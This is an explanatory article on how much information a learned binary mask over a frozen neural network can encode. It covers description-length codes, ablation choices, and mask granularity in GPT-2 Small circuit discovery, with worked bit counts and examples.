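# What a Learned Binary Mask Can Encode: Capacity and Description Length

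## What a learned mask is and what it might encode

A learned binary mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each part of a trained neural network that the mask controls. A one keeps the part active and a zero switches it off. A training procedure picks the entries so that the remaining parts perform a chosen task, such as predicting the right pronoun or closing a bracket. The network's own weights are frozen, meaning they stay fixed while the mask is trained. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use masks to locate the parts responsible for a behaviour. However, the search for a mask can also assemble a behaviour that the whole network never carried out in that way. The number of bits in the mask limits how much the search can have contributed.

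### A frozen network and its units

A neural network computes its output from its input through many multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights. Most work on masks concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this list, the residual stream, as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds its result to. At any depth, the stream equals the encoded input plus the sum of earlier components' results.

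Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. An attention head computes how much weight each token should give to the others, then uses those weights to move information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can delete one and keep the rest. But every later component then receives a different sum and may compute something different, which causes much of the trouble with masks.

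Each mask entry switches one unit of the model on or off, and the researcher chooses the unit's size, or granularity. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, masked whole layers, neurons or single weights. Other researchers mask attention heads or edges. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output into a later component's input. Because all components share one stream, each has an edge to every component after it, so edges far outnumber components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with about 32,000 edges in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small language model. Switching off a head keeps its output from all later components, while switching off an edge keeps it from only one. Some methods combine granularities. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based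 Acoustic Models* (2026) applies a procedure that learns one mask over weights and another over edges.

The units that a mask keeps form a circuit, which researchers offer as a description of the mechanism behind the behaviour.

### Discovery data and ablation

Discovery data are the examples that the training procedure uses to choose the mask. They usually come from a narrow template. In one task that Conmy and colleagues took from earlier work, GPT-2 Small receives sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. The measure of success is the probability the model gives to valid endings minus the probability it gives to the others. Barez and colleagues report that, in this kind of work, a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on the dataset that defines the task. This criterion checks the circuit's outputs on those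 examples but not how the circuit produces them.

Switching a unit off also means putting something in its place, and this replacement is the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the usual choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the unit's activation (the value it computes on a given input) with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average activation over some set of examples.
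- Resample ablation, also called activation patching, replaces it with the activation that the unit had on a different, altered input.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation. Suppose the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is Mary, and the altered input is a similar sentence with three unrelated names. Under resample ablation, the switched-off units still carry whatever the two sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply which name. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to supply the shared information as well. Zero is also an arbitrary value that may lie far from anything the unit normally produces.

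Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code, and one task was to predict whether a variable name is followed by `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair shared a variable name, so patching from one to the other left the name unchanged everywhere and did not reveal the part of the circuit that copies it. They instead used mean ablation, with the means taken over the general training text.

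For such reasons, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit only together with its ablation setting. The paper also lists optimal ablation, in which the replacement values are learned constants. These constants do not appear in the mask, but any count of what a search could have learned has to include them.

### How training finds a mask

Even a modest number of units allows too many masks to try them all. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whichever direction lowers an error, can't train an on-or-off switch directly because the switch has no slope to follow. Training therefore gives each unit a real-valued score and converts the scores into a relaxed mask, whose entries may lie between 0 and 1. It runs the frozen network with each unit scaled by its entry, measures the error on the discovery data, and adjusts the scores. Cao and colleagues draw the relaxed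 entries from a hard concrete distribution, a random variable that often lands exactly on 0 or 1, and train a small output layer alongside the mask. Conmy and colleagues remove that output layer, use each entry to blend the unit's normal activation with its activation on an altered input, and round every entry to 0 or 1 at the end. Gao and colleagues keep the mask strictly binary while the network runs and use a smooth slope only to compute the adjustments. After training, they search for the number of units that exactly meets a target error. These methods also add a sparsity penalty, which increases with the number of units kept.

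### Discovery or construction

These objectives measure only output errors and counts of units. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* applies a procedure with an additional term that rewards masks whose complement, the discarded part of the network, performs badly, but this term is also computed from outputs. No term compares the intermediate steps of the masked network with those of the intact one.

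A mask that performs its task may have isolated a computation that the intact network already uses for that task, which is discovery. Or the choice of what to delete may have created a computation that the intact network does not use for the task, which is construction.

A toy case small enough to list in full makes this concrete. Take one output unit with three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each 0 or 1, and fixed weights of +1, +1 and −1. The unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum is above zero, and otherwise 0. A mask over the weights has three entries, so there are eight masks. With zero ablation they give these functions:

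| Weights kept | The output is 1 when |
|---|---|
| all three | $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than $x_3$ |
| first and second | $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1 |
| first and third | $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ is 0 |
| second and third | $x_2$ is 1 and $x_3$ is 0 |
| first only | $x_1$ is 1 |
| second only | $x_2$ is 1 |
| third only | never |
| none | never |

Eight masks can produce at most eight functions. Here they produce seven distinct ones, because the last two rows show the same function. The intact unit computes only the function in the top row.

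Now suppose the task is to output 1 exactly when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ is 0. The intact unit gets six of the eight possible inputs right. It wrongly outputs 1 when only $x_2$ is on and when all three are on. Deleting the second weight corrects both errors. Someone who looked only at the masked unit would report a perfect circuit for "$x_1$ without $x_3$", but the intact unit does not compute that function. The mask created it by deleting a weight, without changing the weights that remain.

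The choice of ablation also changes the result. With the same mask, replacing $x_2$ with its average of 0.5 instead of zero makes the network output 1 on every input except those where $x_1$ is 0 and $x_3$ is 1.

Similar things happen in language models. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post that replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues, examines a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" after a name. In the intact model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The mask had deleted everything that controls where this head attends, so in the circuit the head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still got the answer because the units it kept as input to the head were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. The post also reports a nonsense version of the task in which the correct continuation was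 "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the ordinary task needed about 10 units for a similar error. One possible explanation, from a comment under the post, is that in a large network one can choose deletions that each have a substantial effect but whose effects cancel in just the way the task requires.

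Gao and colleagues do have evidence that the network depends on a circuit's units. When they delete those units and leave the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapses. But a unit the network depends on can still function differently once its neighbours are removed. In one circuit from the replication, a unit responds negatively to female names after pruning, while in the intact model it responds positively to male names. Construction can therefore use parts that matter for the task, which makes it hard to detect by examining the parts.

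### Description length and the two-part code

We can measure how much information the choice of mask could have supplied by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit it under a stated code. One bit settles one choice between two equally likely options. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, builds on the observation that any regularity in data allows a shorter description. For example, a one-line program can describe a string that repeats 0001 for 10,000 digits, but a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly cannot be shortened.

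Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain the version that suits labelled data. A sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. The sender first transmits a model and then the labels, encoded with the model's help. For a mask, both sides also hold the frozen network, so the mask is the only part of the model left to send:

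$$L(\text{mask}) + L(\text{labels} \mid \text{mask})$$

This is a two-part code. Its second term is the cost of whatever the masked network still gets wrong or is unsure of:

$$L(\text{labels} \mid \text{mask}) = -\log_2 p(\text{labels} \mid \text{inputs, masked network})$$

Encoding a label takes one bit if the masked network assigns it probability 1/2, three bits if the probability is 1/8, and almost no bits if the probability is close to 1.

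In the toy case, sending the eight labels outright takes 8 bits. If the sender and receiver agree beforehand to treat each of the unit's predictions as right with probability 7/8, a label takes about 0.19 bits when the prediction is correct and 3 bits when it is wrong. The intact unit makes two errors, so sending the labels takes about 7.2 bits. With the mask, the sender uses 3 bits to name one of eight masks and about 1.5 bits for the labels, or 4.5 bits in total.

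The description length of a mask depends on the code. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another. A sender who picked the code after seeing the labels could give any favoured mask a short description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that storing a network's weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them. Listing every entry of a mask can also overstate its information when a shorter description exists.

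### What a capacity argument can show

The capacity of a set of masks is the number of different behaviours, or of arbitrary labellings, that they can produce. Eight inputs can be labelled in 256 ways, and the toy unit's masks produce seven of them. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the chance that any mask would fit them all would be 7 in 256, a little under 3%. So when a mask does fit, it is more likely that the labels share some structure with the fixed weights than that the mask has memorised arbitrary labels.

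In general, choosing one mask from a set cannot convey more information than it takes to name that mask, which puts an upper limit on what selection could have added. This limit does not directly establish the mechanism. The toy mask carries only 3 bits but is still a construction, and a large capacity leaves room for construction without showing that any took place.

Researchers borrowed this reasoning from an earlier debate about probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen network's activations to test what they contain. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's success means that the network encodes the property or that the probe has just learned the task. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a related worry that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use. Cao and colleagues proposed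 masks as a remedy, which they called subnetwork probing. They argued that a method that only removes weights has less room to learn a task than one that adds new weights. They compared the two methods by the number of bits needed to transmit each probe's parameters.

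## Counting the bits in a mask

To find a mask's description length, a researcher chooses a code for masks before seeing the result of training, then counts the bits that code uses for the learned mask. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a two-part code for ordinary network parameters has to round real numbers to some precision, and the choice of precision affects the total. Mask entries are already zeros and ones and need no rounding, so the researcher only has to choose the code.

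For example, GPT-2 Small can be treated as a graph of $N = 32{,}491$ edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two masks for choosing the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. One keeps 1,158 edges and the other keeps three.

### Uniform code and code by count

The uniform code uses one bit for each entry, so

$$L_{\text{uniform}} = N$$

Cao and colleagues used this code for its simplicity. It gives both edge masks the same length, 32,491 bits, because it ignores how many units a mask keeps. That length would be appropriate if all masks were equally likely in advance, but a sparsity penalty makes small masks more likely.

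The code by count takes advantage of this. The sender first transmits the number of units kept, $k$, which can be anything from 0 to $N$ and therefore takes $\log_2(N+1)$ bits. The sender then says which of the masks of that size is meant:

$$L_{\text{count}} = \log_2(N+1) + \log_2\binom{N}{k}, \qquad \binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

Factorials of large numbers are awkward, but Stirling's formula gives $\log_2 n! \approx n\log_2 n - n\log_2 e$. When we substitute it for all three factorials, the terms in $\log_2 e$ cancel, which leaves

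$$\log_2\binom{N}{k} \approx -k\log_2\frac{k}{N} - (N-k)\log_2\frac{N-k}{N} = N \cdot H\!\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

Here $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per entry when a fraction $p$ of the entries are ones. It equals 1 when half the entries are ones and 0 when all or none of them are.

This approximation is slightly too long because it codes every entry separately, with probability $p = k/N$ for a one, and so reserves some codewords for masks with a different number of ones. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, correct this by subtracting $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big(2\pi N p(1-p)\big)$.

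For the larger mask, $k/N$ is 0.0356 and $H$ is about 0.222, so $N \cdot H$ is about 7,211 bits. The correction removes 6 bits and encoding the count adds 15. The total is about 7,220 bits, which is a little over a fifth of the uniform figure, or roughly 6 bits per edge kept.

For the three-edge mask it is easier to work directly. Naming one edge out of 32,491 takes just under 15 bits, so naming three in order takes about 45. The order doesn't matter, and three edges have six orders, so we can subtract $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits to get about 42. (The entropy approximation without its correction gives 44.5, so for very small masks the exact formula is better.)

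The 42-bit figure covers only the choice of edges. Stating the count in full would add another 15 bits, for a total of about 57. Grünwald describes a simple code for integers that takes about $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits, or roughly 4 bits for the number three, which would bring the total to about 47.

The code by count does worst when a mask keeps exactly half the units, and even then it uses only about 7 bits more than the uniform code for a mask over 32,491 edges.

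### When density differs between layers

The code by count treats a mask with its edges bunched in a few layers the same as one with its edges spread evenly. A layer-by-layer code sends a separate count for each layer. If layer $l$ has $N_l$ units and the mask keeps $k_l$ of them, then

$$L_{\text{layers}} = \sum_l \left[\log_2(N_l+1) + \log_2\binom{N_l}{k_l}\right] \approx \sum_l \left[\log_2(N_l+1) + N_l \cdot H\!\left(\frac{k_l}{N_l}\right)\right]$$

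Fixing the number of edges kept in each layer leaves fewer masks to choose from, so specifying one never takes more bits. But sending the thirteen counts takes about 137 bits, compared with 15 for a single count. In this graph, 49 edges lead into the first layer, 5,340 into the last, and 157 into the output. Later layers have more incoming edges because their components receive input from more predecessors. If every layer kept the same fraction of its edges, the layer-by-layer code would be about 75 bits longer than the code by count.

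Coding parts of the graph separately saves bits when their densities differ. For example, if one half of the graph contains 90% of the 1,158 edges, coding the halves separately takes about 6,590 bits, over 600 fewer than coding them together.

Real masks differ in this way. Cao and colleagues found that the weights kept for part-of-speech tagging, parsing and recognising names were concentrated in different layers of the language model BERT. Chen and colleagues found masks for the same task that performed equally well but whose edges were distributed markedly differently over the layers. The sender therefore can't assume that a new mask will follow the profile of an old one, and has to include the counts in the message.

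### Codes with a prior

Sometimes both parties already have scores that partly predict the mask. If they agree on a rule that turns each score into a probability $q_i$ that unit $i$ stays on, a mask with entries $m_i$ costs

$$L_{\text{prior}} = -\sum_i \left[m_i\log_2 q_i + (1-m_i)\log_2(1-q_i)\right]$$

An entry takes fewer bits to encode when the rule gave its actual value a higher probability. Suppose the scores put 2,000 of the 32,491 edges on a shortlist, and the rule gives each of these a probability of 1/2 of being kept and every other edge 1/200. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 1,158 kept edges are on the shortlist. The shortlist then takes 2,000 bits, at one bit per edge. The 158 kept edges outside it take about 7.6 bits each, and the remaining edges take about 220 bits altogether. The total is roughly 3,430 bits, less than half of what the code by count needs.

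A good prior can save many more bits. In *Adaptive Compression in Federated Learning via Side Information*, Isik, Pase and colleagues (2023) studied devices that each train a mask over one shared random network. The devices and a server know the average mask probabilities from earlier rounds. Each device sends the server a mask drawn at random from its own probabilities, and the number of bits this takes is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those probabilities and the shared ones. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and for a fixed mask it reduces to the formula above.

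On the image dataset CIFAR-100, the mask's code length fell from 0.98 bits per weight, nearly that of the uniform code, to 0.012, while accuracy fell from 48.8% to 48.0%. At 0.074 bits per weight, accuracy did not fall.

That prior would be unsuitable for judging a circuit, though. The shared probabilities came from earlier training on the same task, so they already contain much of what the mask learned, which the small figure for the last message leaves out. To measure everything the search contributed, the scores have to come from information the receiver already has. They can use the sizes of the frozen weights or activations on unlabelled inputs, but not the correct answers.

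### Why the count is an upper limit

There are about $2^{7205}$ masks that keep exactly 1,158 of the 32,491 edges, so masks of that size can produce at most that many distinct behaviours. The actual number of behaviours is smaller, because many masks differ only in entries that have no effect.

Some kept units are dead, meaning they have no path from the input or no path to the output. The training objective need not rule this out. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), for example, a procedure rounds a trained mask to keep about 2% of the edges, with no guarantee that they form a connected path. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) studied circuits for individual features in an image-recognition network. At the strictest setting, which kept 0.1% of the network, about 81% of circuits had no path from the input to the feature. Circuits found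 at less strict settings often had dead ends, and deleting these gave a smaller circuit with the same function.

How many units are dead depends on the pruning method. *Connectivity Matters* (2021) found that at least nine in ten of the connections kept by LAMP could be inactive, while SynFlow left almost none inactive. If nine in ten of the 1,158 edges were dead, the remaining 116 would take about 1,120 bits instead of 7,220, so removing dead units before counting is worthwhile.

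Whether a unit is dead when all its inputs are off depends on the ablation. Under resample ablation, all its inputs come from the altered prompt, so it computes the same value that would have replaced it, and keeping it makes no difference. Under zero or mean ablation, it outputs a constant that carries no information about the current input but may differ from the replacement value and change the result.

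Some methods can also represent the same circuit with several different masks. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) trains one mask over edges and another over whole components, because edge masks alone were hard to make sparse. Once a component is off, the mask entries for its edges no longer matter, so only the final list of active edges needs counting.

Even without dead units, two masks may compute the same function, as two of the toy unit's eight masks did. Shaw and colleagues define the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces it, so the code length of any mask is an upper limit on the description length of its function. Finding the shortest equivalent mask is usually impractical, so researchers have to use the upper limit instead.

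The three-edge mask shows how loose the limit can be. Its edges form a single chain from the input to the first multilayer perceptron, then to an attention head in a late layer and on to the output. There are about 5.7 trillion ways to choose three edges, which gives the 42 bits. But only about 91,000 of those choices form a chain from input to output, even if we count a head's query, key and value inputs separately. Naming one such chain takes between 16 and 17 bits.

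A mask can also take more bits to write down than it holds about the task. A mask chosen by tossing a coin for each edge before seeing any data takes 32,491 bits to write down but contains no information about the task. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) therefore count only the mutual information between mask and data, which is how much knowing one tells us about the other. For masks of a fixed size this is at most $\log_2\binom{N}{k}$. They could compute it exactly only for very small models, so for a realistic network the code length is the practical upper bound. They also note that trying every mask on the data and keeping the best one creates high mutual information, so avoiding gradient descent does not by itself keep the mutual information low.

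### What the count leaves out

The limit covers only what the mask entries contribute. If training also adjusts something else, that has to go into the total.

The largest omission from the bit count is usually a trained output layer. For part-of-speech tagging, Cao and colleagues trained a layer that turns BERT's 768 activations per token into a score for each of the dataset's 17 tags, which requires 13,056 weights. For the competing probe, they counted each real-valued parameter as between 1 and 32 bits. Even at one bit per weight, the output layer takes about 13,000 bits, while their smallest mask, with one entry for each of 72 weight matrices, takes 72. Leaving out the output layer was reasonable for comparing the two probes because both had one, but it would be a serious mistake in an estimate of how much information training supplied in total. Such an estimate should also include the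 learned replacement values in optimal ablation.

The choice of training settings adds far fewer bits. Three kinds of ablation, two granularities and four penalty strengths give 24 combinations, so naming the winner takes $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits. The receiver needs the granularity and the ablation to run the masked network. If the sender transmits the whole mask, the receiver doesn't need the penalty strength, which only affected how training found the mask, but including it adds just 2 bits and avoids undercounting. A researcher can likewise try all four codes and use the shortest, for 2 extra bits. Even a whole architecture can have a short description in a suitable vocabulary. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes the forward pass of ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, in 86 bits.

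Fractional masks are a bigger problem. An entry that training leaves between 0 and 1 scales its unit instead of switching it on or off. An entry with 256 possible levels can carry up to 8 bits.

Fractional masks produce new behaviours even in the toy unit from the previous section, which can compute seven functions with binary masks and ten with fractional ones. With entries of 1, 0.5 and 0.75, for example, the unit outputs 1 when $x_1$ is on, or when $x_2$ is on and $x_3$ is off, which no binary mask can achieve. So a count of one bit per unit applies only if the researcher rounds the mask and then measures its performance again.

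### Why the frozen weights are free

None of the four code lengths includes the network's weights, because the sender and receiver already have them. Flamich and Gündüz (2026) describe an old method of secret writing that works the same way in *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes*. Two people own the same edition of a book. The sender cuts holes in a card so that the letters showing through spell a message, and sends only the card. The number of bits sent is the number needed to describe where the holes are, however long the book is.

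A short mask can therefore produce a complicated behaviour. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters, which would take about 3.7 billion bits to send at 32 bits each. The 42 bits that select three edges also select all the weights inside the components those edges connect. A low bit count shows that the search made few choices, given a network that may have been expensive to train. It doesn't show that the behaviour is simple.

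It also doesn't show that the network normally uses those parts together. A mask can select parts that together perform a computation the original network never performs, and a simple computation may need only a few parts.

For storing a compressed network, *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks* (2022) counts the bits in the weights as well as the mask, since the user needs both. Random weights add few bits because a computer can regenerate them from a short seed, which Flamich and Gündüz treat as adding a small constant to the description length. Trained weights have no comparably short seed. When judging a circuit, though, the weights should be left out of the count, because the question is what the search for a mask added to a network that already existed.

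## Choosing what to mask: heads, neurons, edges or weights

Before training a mask, a researcher chooses what each entry will turn on or off. This choice determines the mask's length and limits which computations training can produce from the frozen network.

### Units in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron of 3,072 neurons. The residual stream holds 768 numbers per token, so each layer has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 weights and two perceptron matrices of 768 × 3,072. Leaving out the small bias terms, each layer has about 7.1 million weights, and the 12 layers together have about 85 million. The table gives the length of a mask over each kind of unit under the uniform code, and under the code by count for a mask that keeps 5% of the units.

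| Unit | Number of units | Uniform code | Code by count, 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 bits | 7 bits (one layer kept) |
| Attention heads | 144 | 144 bits | 45 bits |
| Perceptron neurons | 36,864 | 36,864 bits | about 10,600 bits |
| Edges | 32,491 | 32,491 bits | about 9,300 bits |
| Weights in the layers | about 85 million | about 85 million bits | about 24.3 million bits |

Edges far outnumber heads partly because each head reads the stream three times. Its query and key inputs determine where it attends, and its value input determines what it moves. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small can read 144 earlier outputs through each of these three inputs, which gives it 432 incoming edges. In CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* counts 3,872,820 edges.

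A researcher can also give each unit a separate entry at every token position, which Conmy and colleagues list as one choice of granularity. For the 13-token prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", this increases a mask over heads from 144 entries to 1,872 and a mask over edges from 32,491 to 422,383. Separate entries for each position work only if all the prompts follow a template, so that a given position always plays the same role.

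Position-specific masks also make it easy to construct a shortcut based on token position. If the correct name is always the fourth token in the discovery data, a mask can cut what later heads read at the second and tenth tokens, where the wrong name appears. The network then outputs the right name without detecting which name occurs twice. Mixing the order of the names in the discovery data removes this shortcut.

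### What each kind of unit can change

The table shows that a mask over neurons and a mask over edges have similar lengths, but they permit quite different changes.

A mask over heads leaves each head's trained weights unchanged and only determines whether the head's output is added to the residual stream. Removing heads changes the stream, so a kept head can produce outputs that it would never produce in the intact network, but all components at a given depth still read the same stream.

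A mask over edges removes that restriction. In a simple example network, components A and B output the numbers $a$ and $b$, and components C and D each read both. C outputs the sum of whatever it receives, and D outputs minus the sum of whatever it receives. The network's output is C plus D, so the intact network outputs zero on every input.

A mask over the four components has 4 bits. With zero ablation it can produce zero, $a$, $b$, $a+b$, and the negatives of the last three, which makes seven functions. A mask over the four edges from A and B to C and D also has 4 bits, but it gives

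$$(m_{AC} - m_{AD})\,a + (m_{BC} - m_{BD})\,b$$

where $m_{AC}$ is the entry for the edge from A to C, and so on. This produces the same seven functions and two more, $a-b$ and $b-a$. To get $a-b$, the mask lets C read only A and lets D read only B. A component mask can't do this because C and D always receive the same sum.

In a transformer, an edge mask can similarly let a head compute its attention pattern from one component's output while copying information from another's. The intact head uses the whole residual stream for both.

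A mask over neurons selects which neurons to keep in a multilayer perceptron. The perceptron's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so this choice can change the function the perceptron computes. Each kept neuron still responds to its input as it was trained to.

A mask over weights can change the neuron itself. If a neuron has weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$, a bias $b$ and a nonlinear function $\phi$, the masked neuron computes

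$$\phi\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} m_j w_j x_j + b\Big)$$

There are $2^d$ ways to set the entries $m_j$, and they give $2^d$ different weight vectors if none of the weights is zero. A hidden neuron in GPT-2 Small has $d = 768$ input weights, so a weight mask can produce $2^{768}$ versions of it, while a neuron mask can only keep it or delete it. In each of these versions, every weight either keeps its trained value or becomes zero.

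At typical densities, a masked neuron's weight vector can point in a very different direction from the trained one. If a mask keeps $k$ of $d$ weights that all have the same size, the cosine similarity between the masked and original vectors is $\sqrt{k/d}$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Keeping 5% of the weights gives about 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees. If the weights are instead drawn from a normal distribution and the mask keeps the largest 5% by magnitude, the similarity is about 0.53, an angle of 58 degrees. Results on subset sums show that, given enough random weights, masks can even approximate networks that were never trained.

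Weight masks and edge masks both include head masks as a special case, since deleting all of a head's weights or outgoing edges deletes the head. Neither type includes the other. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, point out that a weight mask leaves components connected unless it deletes every weight in one of them. On the task of choosing the right name, their weight mask kept 1.87% of the weights but 93.6% of the components, with every edge still in place.

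### What replaces a switched-off unit

The ablation does not alter the number of masks, so it has no effect on the code length. It does affect how many different behaviours those masks produce. If a component outputs $y(x)$ on the current input $x$, and $r$ is the replacement value, a mask entry $m$ passes on

$$m\,y(x) + (1-m)\,r$$

With zero ablation, $r$ is 0. If $r$ is instead the component's output on an altered input $x'$, the expression becomes

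$$y(x') + m\,\big[y(x) - y(x')\big]$$

so the entry only determines whether the difference between the two outputs gets through. Switching everything off then gives the full model's normal output on the altered input.

A mask entry has no effect where the original and altered prompts produce the same activation. In "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17", GPT-2 Small's tokenizer splits the first year into two tokens, 17 and 43. If the altered prompt changes 43 to 01, the activations at the first seven of the ten positions stay the same, because the model's attention heads use only the current and earlier tokens. A mask over heads at each position has 1,440 entries, and 1,008 of them have no effect here, though any of them might under zero ablation.

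Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, object that values from an altered prompt preserve too much of the original. On the name task, they measured a cosine similarity of 0.996 between an edge's values on the original and altered prompts, compared with 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.597 for a completely different sentence. This shows that the replacement supplies much of the context. It doesn't show that the answer leaks through, because two vectors can be almost identical and still differ in the part that identifies the name.

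The difference matters when someone switches the type of ablation after the search. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC method goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output when their values are replaced with values from an altered input. When Yu and colleagues ran an ACDC circuit for the name task with zeros instead, it chose the right name 51.6% of the time, close to chance. They correctly conclude that such circuits can't do the task by themselves, but the search never required the circuit to work without the altered-input values on the removed edges.

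Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. They say that when replacing activations with zeros or means takes them outside their normal range, training may find a new solution instead of the network's own. Activations from an altered input with a different answer push the circuit toward the wrong answer, so the circuit has to include units that tell the two inputs apart.

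Conmy and colleagues found some evidence for this when they searched for circuits that repeat an earlier sequence in "reset" networks, which lack the trained ability. Two methods that select whole components could partly reproduce the target outputs when the removed components' values were replaced with zeros. When values from altered inputs were used instead, only the method that trains a mask still could, and only to some extent. Using altered inputs therefore seems to reduce how much the selection can construct the behavior, but doesn't rule it out.

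Replacing an excluded component's activation with its value on an altered prompt can also help a circuit in a way that replacing it with zero cannot. Some components push against the correct answer. If the task is to choose "he" or "she" and the altered name always has the other gender, the replacement makes such a component push against the wrong answer instead, so the circuit benefits from a component that the mask excludes. Altered prompts that favour neither answer avoid this problem.

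### Edge masks and joint masks on one task

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* replaces the value carried by each deleted edge with the value computed on an altered input. A normal transformer keeps only the running total of component outputs in the residual stream, so Edge Pruning stores each output separately and lets each later component compute its own sum. Training keeps the masked network's predictions over the whole vocabulary close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the proportion of deleted edges towards a target.

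Edge Pruning used 200 training examples of the name task, written from 30 templates, to find a circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 Small's edges. This circuit matched the model about as well as an ACDC circuit with 3.2% of the edges. The comparison used 36,084 separate test examples, whereas earlier work had often tested circuits on the same examples used to find them.

The same method kept 1,041 of CodeLlama-13B's nearly four million edges for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False", using a training set of 3,840 expressions. The resulting circuit was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. Specifying these few edges still takes about 13,900 bits, or 13 bits per edge, because there are so many to choose from.

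DiscoGP, a method by Yu and colleagues, masks both weights and edges, and researchers later applied it to acoustic models. It normally uses zero ablation. Its objective rewards the circuit for producing the full model's top answer and the discarded part for performing at chance. After training, the method removes dead edges.

Together, their two papers let us compare units on the name task in GPT-2 Small, with every deleted unit set to zero. Accuracy is how often the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one. The last column uses the code by count.

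| Units masked | Share kept | Accuracy | Mask length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole perceptrons | 83.9% | 99.2% | about 100 bits |
| Edges | 2.97% | 100% | about 6,300 bits |
| Weights | 1.87% | 98.4% | about 11.4 million bits |
| Weights and edges | 1.79% of weights, 2.03% of edges | 100% | about 11.0 million bits |

All four masks perform the task almost perfectly, although their lengths differ by a factor of about 100,000. The shortest mask is the least useful explanation because it keeps most of the network. In the joint mask, nearly all the bits are for weights, and fewer than 5,000 are for edges. Repeated runs of edge-only and joint methods can also produce different circuits, as Chen and colleagues found with edge masks.

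Accuracy on two names is a weak requirement, however. Yu and colleagues measure divergence from the full model over the candidate answers only, and report 0.02 for the joint mask. They think a circuit for one task shouldn't have to reproduce unrelated predictions. When Haider and colleagues ran DiscoGP, its circuit gave the right name the higher probability 93.1% of the time, but its divergence over the whole vocabulary was 6.69, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Edge Pruning trains on the whole vocabulary and DiscoGP does not, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of units alone. Still, if a circuit gives Mary a higher probability than John but its other predictions are very different from the model's, it is doubtful evidence of how the model arrives at Mary.

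### Neurons and learned features

Haider and colleagues mask components of several sizes at once. They avoid masking edges, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the mask has an entry for the attention block, the perceptron block, and each of the 12 heads, 768 attention neurons, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 perceptron outputs. That makes 55,464 entries over 12 layers, one fewer than the 55,465 trainable parameters they report. Switching off a block or head also switches off everything inside it. They replace the values of switched-off components with values from an altered input, and they train the mask on 200 examples of the name task.

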